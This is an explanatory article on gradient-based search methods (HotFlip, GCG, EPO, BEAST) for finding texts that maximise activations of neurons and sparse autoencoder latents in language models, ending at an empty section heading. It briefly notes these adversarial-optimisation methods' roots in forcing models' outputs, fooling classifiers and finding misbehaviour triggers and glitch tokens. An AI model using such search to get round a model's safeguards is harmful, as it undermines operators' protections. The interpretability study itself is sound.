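# How reliably gradient-based search elicits target activations in language model latents

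## What it means to elicit a latent's activation

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. To do this, it calculates many intermediate numbers, some of which each rise on a recognisable kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. A *latent* is any such internal quantity that a researcher can read off as a single number for a given text, and that number is the latent's *activation*. *Eliciting* the activation means finding a text that makes it high. People do this to learn what a latent responds to, or to find an input that would trigger some behaviour before a user encounters it.

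Gradient-based search automates finding text that activates a latent, using the model's derivatives to estimate which changes to a text will raise the activation. It descends from feature visualisation, which does the same with images. Text is harder because a program can't change a word slightly, the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. The search may return a text that strongly activates the latent but has little to do with the latent's ordinary role, or it may find only weak activation when a far better text exists.

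### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called an *embedding*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer, the standard design for language models, then processes these vectors. They pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which copies information from one token's position to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every position on its own. Both parts read the vector at a position and add their output to it. This running sum is called the *residual stream*, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus every output so far.

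Attention in these models only carries information forwards, so the activation at a token depends on just that token and the ones before it. The residual stream also has no "privileged basis", as Elhage and colleagues put it. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get the same behaviour. We therefore have no more reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful than any other direction in the space.

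### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoder units

The most obvious target is a neuron, a unit in an MLP. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to get one number.

A direction is more general, since it can be any vector *v* in activation space. Its activation is the dot product of *v* with the model's vector *x* at some position. If *x* is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the activation is 2.0. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) drew some of their targets at random from the 5,120-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-12B, an open model, and standardised the stream before taking the dot product. Other directions come from training, such as a *probe*, which is fitted to tell two kinds of text apart.

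A drawback of both neurons and random directions is that many of them have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

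Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues work through a toy model with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each calling for a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires on one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires on two. Training for next-token prediction can therefore favour a neuron with two meanings even without superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that neurons with one meaning can occur in the same layer as polysemantic ones, perhaps because the network dedicates them to its most frequent features.

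A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a shallow second network that researchers train, once the language model is finished, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few active units out of many thousands. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

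$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the model's activation vector, with *n* entries, and *f(x)* is a list of *M* unit activations, with *M* much larger than *n*. The decoder adds up the columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub>, each weighted by its unit's activation, to get an approximation of *x*. The function σ sets most of the list to zero. In Gemma Scope σ is the JumpReLU, which leaves a value alone if it exceeds a threshold learned for that unit and replaces it with zero otherwise: with a threshold of 2, an input of 5 stays 5 and an input of 1.9 becomes 0. Training minimises

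$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second counts the active units and charges λ for each.

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that without a sparsity penalty, an encoder with more units than inputs could memorise the activations. The penalty makes the encoder rebuild each activation from a handful of units. If the model holds many features and any one text involves only a few, the encoder will do this best when its units correspond to those features.

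Bricken and colleagues tested this expectation on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using an SAE of 4,096 units that they had trained on its activations. One author, who did not know which items were neurons, scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 neurons and SAE units for how well a single explanation fitted them. A score above 8 meant roughly that the item made good sense. The median neuron scored 0 and the median range of an SAE unit scored 12. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar result from automated scoring that compared SAE units with directions from other methods.

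Units respond more specifically when they are strongly active than when they are weakly active. One unit in the study by Bricken and colleagues responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic accounts for 25% of the tokens that barely activate the unit and 98% of those that activate it above 5. A weak activation is therefore poor evidence that the text contains what the unit usually responds to, which is one reason to search for strong activations.

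Gemma Scope is an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues trained its smaller SAEs, which have 16,384 units each, on 4 billion tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two equations for the newer Gemma 3 models. Both teams call the units "latents" and reserve "feature" for the concepts the language model is supposed to represent, since a unit may not match one. In this usage, a neuron or a direction also counts as a latent.

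### The search problem

Write *f(t)* for the activation of the chosen latent on a text *t*. The task is to find

$$t^* = \arg\max_t f(t)$$

over all token sequences of some permitted length. For an SAE latent, *f(t)* means running the language model on *t*, taking the activation vector at the right layer, and applying one row of the encoder. The decoder plays no part. Checking a single text is quick. Checking all of them is out of the question: a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>56</sup> prompts of twelve tokens. Methods such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore use gradients to pick which few token swaps to try.

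A latent has an activation at every token, so *f(t)* also needs a rule for combining these activations into one number. For a four-token text with activations 0, 0, 12 and 0, *f(t)* is 0 if the rule uses the last token's activation, 12 if it uses the highest activation, and 3 if it uses the average. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the last token's activation. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest activation for its main results and the average over the whole sequence for a second set.

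The first two rules are closely related. Because information only flows forwards, cutting a text off right after its highest-activating token makes that token the last one without changing its activation. The average, by contrast, favours texts that keep the latent active throughout, so it suits a latent for the French language better than one for the question mark.

### Top dataset examples

Most interpretability work uses a corpus instead of a search. The researcher runs the model over a large body of text and lists the passages where each latent is most active, called the latent's *top dataset examples*. For Gemma Scope, anyone can look these up on the website Neuronpedia.

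A scan of this kind takes as long for one latent as for ten thousand, since a single pass through the corpus yields activations for all of them. A search has to be run separately for each latent. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per latent on one A40 GPU, and Thompson and colleagues report about 200 seconds on an RTX A6000 with a larger model. Graham and colleagues measured 1.05 seconds per step, so 150 steps from each of three starting texts would take about eight minutes. Even at 80 seconds per latent, searching for all 16,384 latents of one Gemma Scope SAE would take one GPU 15 days, and the smallest Gemma 2 model has 26 layers, each with its own SAEs. Scanning a corpus is therefore much faster for surveys. Search is practical for a handful of latents, or for a target that nobody has scanned for, such as a new probe or a combination of two latents.

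Search also has to find inputs that scanning a corpus would probably miss, such as rare triggers. A phrase that occurs once in a billion tokens has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a scan of 100 million. Thompson and colleagues used search to find that the misspelling "exmaple" strongly activates a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example", and they note that finding it by scanning would take a large dataset. The same neuron responds even more strongly to "i.e. for example", which hardly anyone writes and which their scan did not find. Inputs like this lie outside any corpus of ordinary text, but a user trying to make a model misbehave might well type one.

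Cardoso and colleagues add that search can separate features that happen to occur together. If every top example for a latent in the corpus is a French recipe, the examples don't show whether the latent responds to French or to cooking, whereas a search can try French text that isn't about food. But a program that only maximises activation won't necessarily remove the food words if they don't lower the activation, so someone still has to test French and cooking separately.

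They also argue that search gives causal grounding because it constructs inputs that cause the activation. The contrast with corpus examples seems too strong, since a corpus passage causes its activation just as much as an invented prompt does. In either case, isolating the cause requires changing one part of the text and measuring the activation again.

Both approaches look only at the highest activations, so they can miss what a latent responds to at lower ones. According to Bricken and colleagues, many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one reads only their top dataset examples, but their other meanings appear at lower activations. Finding an input with a still higher activation does not correct this.

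### Measuring what a search has found

An activation of 30 is hard to interpret by itself because some latents never get that high on any known text, while others routinely exceed it. Cardoso and colleagues also found that top activations are typically much larger in later layers. They therefore compare each prompt with the latent's dataset examples in two ways.

The *activation ratio* is the prompt's activation divided by that of the top dataset example. If the top example reaches 40, a prompt that reaches 30 has a ratio of 0.75, and one that reaches 60 has a ratio of 1.5. Graham and colleagues normalise their activations in the same way.

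The *activation rank* is the prompt's rank by activation among the top 15 dataset examples, excluding duplicates. Rank 1 means the prompt's activation is higher than all 15, and rank 16 means it is lower than all of them. If the examples have activations of 40, 39, 38 and so on down to 26, a prompt at 30.5 is below ten of them and ranks 11th. If the top example were at 40 and the rest were below 25, the same prompt would rank 2nd, although its ratio would be 0.76 in both cases.

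Both numbers compare the search result with the highest activation found in one particular corpus, not with the highest that any text could produce, which is unknown. Adding text to the corpus can raise that activation but not lower it. A ratio of 1.3 shows that the search beat the scan, but the true maximum may still be several times higher. The ratio is undefined for a latent that never fired during the scan.

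A separate measure records whether the prompt reads like language. *Cross-entropy* is the average surprise of a language model at each token of the prompt:

$$\text{CE}(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the surprises are 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61, and the cross-entropy is their average, 2.53. Lower cross-entropy means more predictable text, and researchers use predictability as a stand-in for fluency.

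The threshold for fluency is partly a matter of choice. Thompson and colleagues measured twelve-token slices of the Pile, a large public text collection, and got an average of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. That average corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 40 per token. They treat prompts below 6, about two standard deviations above the average, as within the range of ordinary text. Graham and colleagues accept anything from 3 to 9. They set a floor because very low values often come from text that repeats one word, which a model predicts easily. Their ceiling is generous. A value of 9 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 8,000 per token and is almost five standard deviations above the Pile average, though the two teams used different models and prompt lengths.

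Within those limits, cross-entropy agrees well with human judgement. Graham and colleagues had five people rate the fluency of 80 machine-edited story sentences from 0 to 5, and the average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.94 with negative cross-entropy. They still call the measure imperfect, because it gives better scores to generic sentences and the same text can get different scores from different models.

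## How gradients are used to choose tokens

If *x* holds the pixel values of an image and *f(x)* is the activation of some neuron, the gradient ∇*f(x)* lists how fast the activation rises as each pixel gets brighter. Feature visualisation repeats the update

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla f(x)$$

with a small step size η. The gradient predicts the effect of a small step almost exactly, and whatever the step produces is still an image. Sentences offer neither advantage. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can fade from green to red, whereas the word "green" cannot fade into the word "red", because nothing in between makes sense.

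The model converts each token into an embedding, whose entries can vary continuously, so a gradient can be computed with respect to the embedding. Early methods adjusted the embeddings directly and then looked for matching tokens. GCG keeps real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to predict which replacements would help.

### Searching between the words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, ran gradient ascent directly on the embedding vectors of a short phrase, then replaced each vector with the nearest real word. They tested this on Imaginet, a small model trained on about 566,000 image captions. The optimized vectors were far from any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the closest one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The resulting phrases did worse than the best phrases from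 a corpus.

Replacing an optimised vector with the nearest real token is called *projection*, and it can lose nearly all of the activation. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) measured the possible loss in BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. For each of 924 neurons, the researchers optimised a one-word input without requiring it to match a real word, and they also tried every item in BERT's vocabulary of 30,522. The optimised vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best real words averaged 1.28, so projection could have kept at most about 3% of the activation on average. The word nearest to the optimised vector was different from the best word for 99.7% of the neurons. The average similarity between the optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.124, which is lower than the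 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit".

Baeumel and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the word that activates a neuron most doesn't faithfully explain it. That inference is debatable, because BERT ordinarily receives only embeddings of real tokens, so a neuron's response to a vector that matches no token may have little to do with its role. They also tested only single words, and a neuron that responds only to a whole phrase would activate weakly on all of them.

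The other early approach was to optimise a blend of words. A *one-hot vector* has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix *M*, which has one row per token, picks out that token's embedding. For a whole prompt this gives

$$E = XM$$

where *E* holds the embeddings and each row of *X* is one-hot. If the rows of *X* may hold other numbers, gradient ascent can work on *X* directly. Poerner and colleagues found that unrestricted entries can become very large or negative, unlike anything in training. Passing each row through a softmax, which makes the entries positive and makes them sum to 1, prevents this, but the search may then settle on an even blend of many words. They therefore used the *Gumbel-Softmax*:

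$$p = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\log p^{\text{smx}} + g}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *p*<sup>smx</sup> is the row after the ordinary softmax, *g* is random noise and τ is a temperature that the search gradually lowers. Without the noise, a blend of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at τ = 1 becomes 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.1 the leading word has a weight of 0.999, so the blend becomes a single word by the end of the run.

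On Imaginet, the Gumbel-Softmax phrases activated the target neurons more strongly than the best corpus phrases did. For one neuron, which predicts the word "race", corpus search returned a phrase about horse racing that produced an activation of 9.45. The optimised phrase combined horse and motorbike words and reached 13.32.

The results were much less dependable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that most activated the neuron. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but many others failed to get back to their starting level. To find out why, they let the search change a single word and separately tested every word in the vocabulary at that position. The search had given the best word, "hands", a very low weight in the blend, and it dropped out as the temperature fell. That left only the word fragments "pile",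 "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

Another obstacle appeared in a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings. A gradient computed at one of those words may not show that "for" is nearby.

The same technique did much better when the target was a whole layer. Bäuerle and Wexler recorded all of a layer's activations on a known sentence, started from random words and recovered much of the sentence, especially from early layers. This may be because a layer provides hundreds of numbers to match at each token, while a neuron provides only one. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) also blends tokens, using a softmax over the vocabulary, but to find a label for a feature rather than an input that activates it.

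Projection still fails on recent models. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) looked for 20-token suffixes that make a model answer in German. The suffix had to reproduce the activations that a *steering vector*, a direction added to the residual stream to change behaviour, would cause. With 20 free vectors in place of the tokens, Gemma-2-2B answered 29 of 30 prompts in German and Qwen3-1.7B answered 28. When Akar projected each vector to the nearest token, neither model answered any prompt in German. A modified GCG, which searched over real tokens from the start, did worse than the free vectors but far better than projection, with 16 and 24 German answers at the same steering strength.

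A compromise called PEZ projects the continuous vectors onto their nearest real tokens at every step. It computes the gradient at those tokens and applies it to the continuous vectors, so each gradient comes from a real prompt. But the continuous vectors still have to move far enough for the nearest token to change.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

The alternative is to keep the prompt discrete and use gradients to predict how much each possible swap would change the activation. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) developed this method in *HotFlip* to fool classifiers that read text character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about the Soweto township changed their classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

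The derivation uses one-hot vectors again. Suppose position *p* holds token *a* and we want to replace it with token *b*. The one-hot row at that position changes by −1 at entry *a* and by +1 at entry *b*, and everything else stays the same. To first order, the change in *f* is each entry's change multiplied by its derivative:

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{p,b}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{p,a}}$$

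The model computes the embedding by multiplying this row by *M*, so the chain rule turns each derivative into a dot product. Write *e*<sub>b</sub> for the embedding of token *b* and *g*<sub>p</sub> for the gradient of *f* with respect to the embedding at position *p*. Then ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>p,b</sub> equals *e*<sub>b</sub> · *g*<sub>p</sub>, and

$$\Delta f \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_p$$

The *gradient estimate* is the new embedding minus the old one, times the gradient. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the one-hot form. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the embedding form to pick the replacements that would most harm a model trained on the text. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) lists one-hot gradients and embedding gradients as different techniques, but the derivation above shows that both rank the tokens at a given position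 identically.

The estimate is useful because it takes little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the model give *g*<sub>p</sub> at every position, and a matrix multiplication then scores every token at every position. For a prompt of twelve tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this predicts the effects of about 600,000 changes, which would take 600,000 forward passes to measure directly.

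Ebrahimi and colleagues combine several edits by recomputing the gradient after each one and following the most promising sequences of edits in parallel. This fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the news items, even when success required the classifier to have 90% confidence in the wrong label.

### When the prediction is wrong

The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the gradient at the current token. It is accurate for small changes to the embedding, but swapping one token for another can change the embedding too much for the estimate to remain accurate.

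A small example shows how badly this can go. Let embeddings have two coordinates, let *f(x, y)* = *xy*, and let the current token sit at (1, 0), where *f* is 0. The gradient of *xy* is (*y*, *x*), which here equals (0, 1). Three other tokens are available:

| Token | Embedding | Step from (1, 0) | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 2) | (−1, 2) | +2 | 0 |
| B | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | +1 | +2 |
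| C | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | −1 | +1 |

The estimate ranks A first, although A leaves *f* at 0. It ranks B, the best choice, second. It ranks C last and predicts a loss, although C is an improvement.

In this case, the true change equals the predicted change plus an error, which is the product of the step's two coordinates: −2 for A, +1 for B and +2 for C. If the step were a tenth as long in the same direction, the prediction would shrink tenfold and the error a hundredfold. An image search can shorten its steps, but a token search has to move all the way to another token. Such products are common in transformers because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

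Wu and colleagues also attribute the estimate's inaccuracy to the distance between tokens, so their program applies the estimate only to the 32 tokens nearest the current one. It then measures the eight most promising. The program searches for *glitch tokens*, which disrupt a model's output, and across ten models it found about 10% more of them than earlier methods did with the same number of checks.

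Glitch tokens often lie close together in embedding space, so short steps are well suited to finding them. Short steps look riskier for latents. With the BERT neuron that responded to "for", a search limited to short steps would have to pass through neighbouring words that barely activate the neuron.

### The GCG loop

GCG copes with unreliable predictions by using them only to draw up a shortlist. Its inventors wanted to make a model begin its answer with a chosen string, but the loop works for any objective with a gradient. To maximise a latent's activation, it runs as follows:

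1. Start from a prompt of *n* tokens, either random or supplied by the user.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient estimate for every token at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the highest predicted change.
4. Create *B* candidate prompts. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random token from that position's shortlist.
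5. Run the model on all *B* candidates and measure their actual activations.
6. Make the candidate with the highest activation the new current prompt.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 a fixed number of times.

In the example with tokens A, B and C, a shortlist of one contains only A, and the search gains nothing. A shortlist of two adds B, and the measurement in step 5 shows that B is better. C is measured only when the shortlist holds all three tokens, and by then the estimate no longer excludes any tokens.

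Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on ten-token prompts with *k* = 512 and *B* = 32. The shortlists for one prompt hold 5,120 swaps, and each step tests at most 32 of them, fewer than 1%. GCG picks uniformly from each shortlist, so the token ranked first is no more likely to be tested than the one ranked 512th. This makes GCG fairly tolerant of errors near the top of the ranking, but less tolerant of errors that keep good tokens off the shortlist, because those tokens are never tested. A larger *k* lets more of them in, but spreads the same number of tests over more poor candidates.

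Every candidate consists of real tokens, so the projection problem does not arise. A user could reproduce the activation measured in step 5 by typing the prompt, provided the text splits into the same tokens again.

The candidates in step 6 do not include the current prompt, so if they are all worse than it, the search still moves to one of them. A program should therefore store the best prompt it has seen and return that instead of the last one.

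The loop does not select for readable text, and it often produces strings of unrelated fragments. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) adds a fluency term and keeps several prompts at once.

### BEAST: searching without gradients

BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack) draws candidate tokens from the language model's predictions. In the core algorithm, as Cardoso and colleagues describe it, BEAST keeps a set of *k*<sub>1</sub> prompts, called the beam. It makes *k*<sub>2</sub> copies of each prompt and adds a different token to each copy, sampled from the model's most probable next tokens. It then measures the activation of every extended prompt and keeps the best *k*<sub>1</sub>. For example, if *k*<sub>1</sub> is 2 and *k*<sub>2</sub> is 3, "the old" and "a small" would produce six three-word prompts, of which BEAST would keep two.

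The comparison used BEAST with a beam of 128 and 32 extensions for each prompt in the beam, so adding one token means scoring up to 4,096 prompts. Scoring each prompt takes little compute because BEAST needs no backward pass, and a single forward pass gives both the activation and the next-token probabilities.

BEAST and GCG therefore miss different candidate tokens. BEAST favours text that continues naturally, so it seldom tries a token that is improbable after the current words, even if that token would activate the latent strongly. GCG can try such a token if the gradient-based estimate is favourable, and it can revise any position, while BEAST only adds tokens to the end.

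Adding tokens only at the end causes a problem when the objective is the activation at the last token. Cardoso and colleagues imagine a latent that fires only on the token "foo". Each new token becomes the last one, so the search has to keep appending "foo" to maintain the activation, which produces "foo foo foo". A better prompt might have a single "foo" with more suitable words before it. Their method, ADAPT, also begins with a beam search, but it inserts tokens in the middle as well.

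### Three reasons why a search fails

In the example with A, B and C, the search fails because the estimate is inaccurate. A single swap would help, but it ranks too low to be tried. Cardoso and colleagues also found the estimate noisy on SAE latents. One can check for this problem by testing every token in the vocabulary at one position, as Bäuerle and Wexler did when they found "hands". If a much better token turns up outside the shortlist, the estimate was inaccurate, and a larger shortlist or candidates from another source should help.

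A greedy search can also fail when every prediction is right. Suppose a latent reaches 10 on "s'il vous plaît", 4 on "if you please" and 1 on anything else, and treat each word as one token. Any single swap in the English phrase lowers the activation to 1. Reaching the French phrase takes three swaps, and the activation stays at 1 until the third. Even if GCG accepts the first swap, the next swap that raises the activation most is the one that restores the English phrase. "If you please" is a *local optimum*, a prompt that no single permitted edit improves even though a much better prompt exists.

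When no single token swap improves the prompt, better estimates and longer shortlists don't help. Graham and colleagues argue that escaping may require coordinated changes to several tokens, and they use a second language model to propose them. A simpler remedy is to run the search from several starting prompts. Thompson and colleagues report that GCG and EPO often get stuck in this way, so they periodically discard all but one of their prompts and continue from there.

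The third cause is that the target latent has zero gradient while it is inactive. A JumpReLU outputs 0 unless the *pre-activation* *z*, the latent's weighted sum of inputs, exceeds the threshold θ. Below θ its slope is also 0, so the gradient is 0 at every token of the prompt. The estimated change is then 0 for every swap, and GCG's shortlist is arbitrary.

An inactive latent provides no gradient, and measuring the candidates' activations helps only if one of them crosses the threshold. If the threshold θ is 2, a swap that raises the pre-activation *z* from 0.5 to 1.9 scores 0, and so does a swap that lowers it to −3. BEAST needs no gradient, but it also cannot rank prompts that all score 0. A gradient is easier to get when *f* is the highest activation anywhere in the prompt, because any active token can provide one, than when *f* is the activation at the last token.

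*Jumping Ahead* (2024) discusses a different missing gradient in the same function. An SAE's training loss provides no gradient for adjusting the threshold θ, so the paper substitutes an artificial one in a narrow window around θ. This helps set the threshold during training but does not help a later search over texts whose pre-activations are far below it.

For such a search, the obvious remedy is to maximise *z* itself and apply the threshold only when reporting the result. *z* is a weighted sum, so it has no flat region of its own, and neither does the dot product that defines a direction. Any text that raises *z* above θ activates the latent. However, Cardoso and colleagues note that the directions of different latents overlap, which causes interference, especially at low activations. Early in the search, a small rise in *z* can therefore come from text related to another latent, and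 following it may lead the search to a local optimum.

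## Evolutionary prompt search on neurons, random directions and early SAE latents

Thompson and colleagues published Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) in January 2024. It keeps GCG's gradient shortlist, but a single run returns prompts ranging from almost ordinary text that activates the latent moderately to gibberish that activates it strongly. Later researchers extended EPO to SAE latents or used it as a baseline.

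### The objective and the population

EPO maximises the activation minus a charge for unpredictable text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,\text{CE}(t)$$

Here *f(t)* is the activation, CE(*t*) is the cross-entropy of the prompt, and λ is a weight of zero or more. At λ = 1, a swap that raises the cross-entropy by 2 improves the objective only if it raises the activation by more than 2.

One run on a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B found the four prompts below, among others. The last three columns give the value of the objective for three choices of λ.

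| Activation | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 3.75 | −0.42 | −3.80 | −37.5 |
| 2.59 | 4.40 | 2.15 | −1.81 | −41.4 |
| 4.71 | 6.31 | 4.08 | −1.60 | −58.4 |
| 6.71 | 11.96 | 5.51 | −5.25 | −112.9 |

At λ = 0.1, the last of the four is best, a jumble that includes "shinelicense Copyright Sent". At λ = 10, the first is best. It ends with "members held a meeting" and doesn't activate the neuron at all. The right weight also depends on the latent. If its activations are in the hundreds, a λ of 1 has little effect.

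Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing λ in advance, so they used eight values at once, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. EPO keeps one prompt for each value. This set of prompts is the population, and the loop works on all of it:

1. Start from eight random prompts of twelve tokens.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency term, and shortlist 512 tokens at each position.
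3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and change one token in each copy to a random token from the shortlist.
4. Measure the activation and cross-entropy of all 256 copies.
5. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the copy with the highest *L*<sub>λ</sub>.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, 300 times in all.

With a single prompt and λ = 0, this is GCG. Each run produces a *Pareto frontier*, the set of prompts that no other prompt in the run beats on both activation and fluency. The user can then choose how much fluency to give up for higher activation. One run evaluates 76,800 prompts.

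In step 5, the same copy can win for several values of λ. When Thompson and colleagues required eight different winners, the search did substantially worse. But allowing repeats can leave the population with only slight variations on one prompt. Cardoso and colleagues later found EPO weaker than GCG on SAE latents and attributed this to that convergence.

EPO restarts every 30 iterations to get out of local optima. It draws a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the prompt that scores best under it and deletes the others, so all later prompts descend from that one. The frontier gets much worse at first, but within about ten iterations it is typically better than before the restart at every level of fluency. Graham and colleagues report that EPO often gets stuck even with restarts.

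The fluency term also creates local optima. If an important word consists of two tokens, changing only one leaves a broken word, which sharply raises the cross-entropy and may not raise the activation, even if changing both tokens would improve the combined objective. Thompson and colleagues suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens. They also mention averaging the gradient over several neighbouring prompts, which might make the estimate more accurate.

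They did not tune the settings systematically, and they warn that EPO fails to produce fluent text with poor settings. In their rough experience, a shortlist of 32 tokens instead of 512 speeds up convergence but makes the prompts much less fluent. The model that measures fluency can differ from the one that contains the latent, provided both split text into the same tokens. Using larger models to measure fluency gave prompts that people found easier to understand. For simplicity, the experiments on Pythia-12B used that model for both purposes.

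### Sixty runs on one neuron

The clearest evidence on reliability comes from Thompson and colleagues, who ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 with the same settings and different random seeds. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6, so in at least one run no reasonably fluent prompt activated the neuron.

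The neuron was the same in every run, so the fourfold difference between 2.4 and 10.2 is entirely due to the search. A single result of 2.4 would be a valid lower bound on the neuron's maximum activation but a very poor estimate of it. The true maximum may also be higher than 10.2, which is only the best of 60 attempts.

The obvious response is to run the search more than once. If a fraction *p* of runs comes close to the best known activation, the chance that at least one of *n* independent runs does so is

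$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For *p* = 0.25, this gives 25% for one run, 76% for five and 94% for ten. The range from 2.4 to 10.2 doesn't determine *p*, which could be very different for another neuron. But the formula shows why a search with a modest success rate can still be useful if the user runs it several times. The 60 runs took about 200 seconds each, or roughly three hours and twenty minutes of GPU time in total.

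Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO's prompts for this neuron with the top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the corpus examples. The researchers list similarly fluent prompts with activations of about 7, so the best comparable corpus text probably reached about 6. The worst of the 60 EPO runs fell far below 6. EPO beat the corpus examples on this neuron because the researchers could pick from many runs, and someone who ran it once might have found the corpus more informative.

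### What the "example" neuron responds to

The strongest prompts from the 60 runs have an obvious theme. Nearly all of them contain some way of introducing an example, usually at the very end:

| Kind of phrase | Phrase in the prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | "so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| Ordinary | "(eg" | 4.95 | 5.93 |
| Spanish | "ejemplo" | 9.66 | 7.64 |
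| Misspelt | "Exsample" | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| Misspelt | "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Combined | "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Combined | "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| Combined | "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| Highest found | "(so for example" | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| Highest found | "example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The Spanish word and the misspellings show that the neuron doesn't depend on one particular token, since a word like "exampl" probably splits into different tokens from "example".

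The combined phrases are harder to interpret. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately, so a prompt with two of them activates it more. In their summary of the work, they report that "example f.ie." activates the neuron more strongly than "f. example", "f.ex." or "i.e", although it probably never appeared in the model's training data. They call such prompts adversarial because they seem to exploit how the neuron works.

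The activations in the table only weakly support this idea. "Example f.ie." reaches 7.43, barely above the 7.34 of an ordinary "so for example", and the prompt with the highest activation ends with a plain "example,". The words before the phrase also affect the activation. "So for example" reaches 7.34 at the end of a fairly normal sentence about a frequency and 10.13 after a string of words that includes "percent" and "number". That difference of almost 3 is larger than most differences between the phrases.

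Several of the other prompts mention numbers or percentages. Perhaps the neuron responds most to examples in quantitative text, or these words helped by chance in a few runs. Finding out would require changing the end of the prompt while keeping the start fixed, then doing the reverse.

The theme disappears at lower activations. Thompson and colleagues found many prompts that produced activations of up to 5 but were unrelated to the examples. Only above that level did the neuron respond mainly to example phrases. The spread between runs can therefore mislead users about the neuron's meaning as well as its strength, because a run that stalls at 2.4 may return a text about something else. More steps or more starts can correct the mistake, but the user cannot detect it from the failed run alone.

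### Neurons that stay unclear

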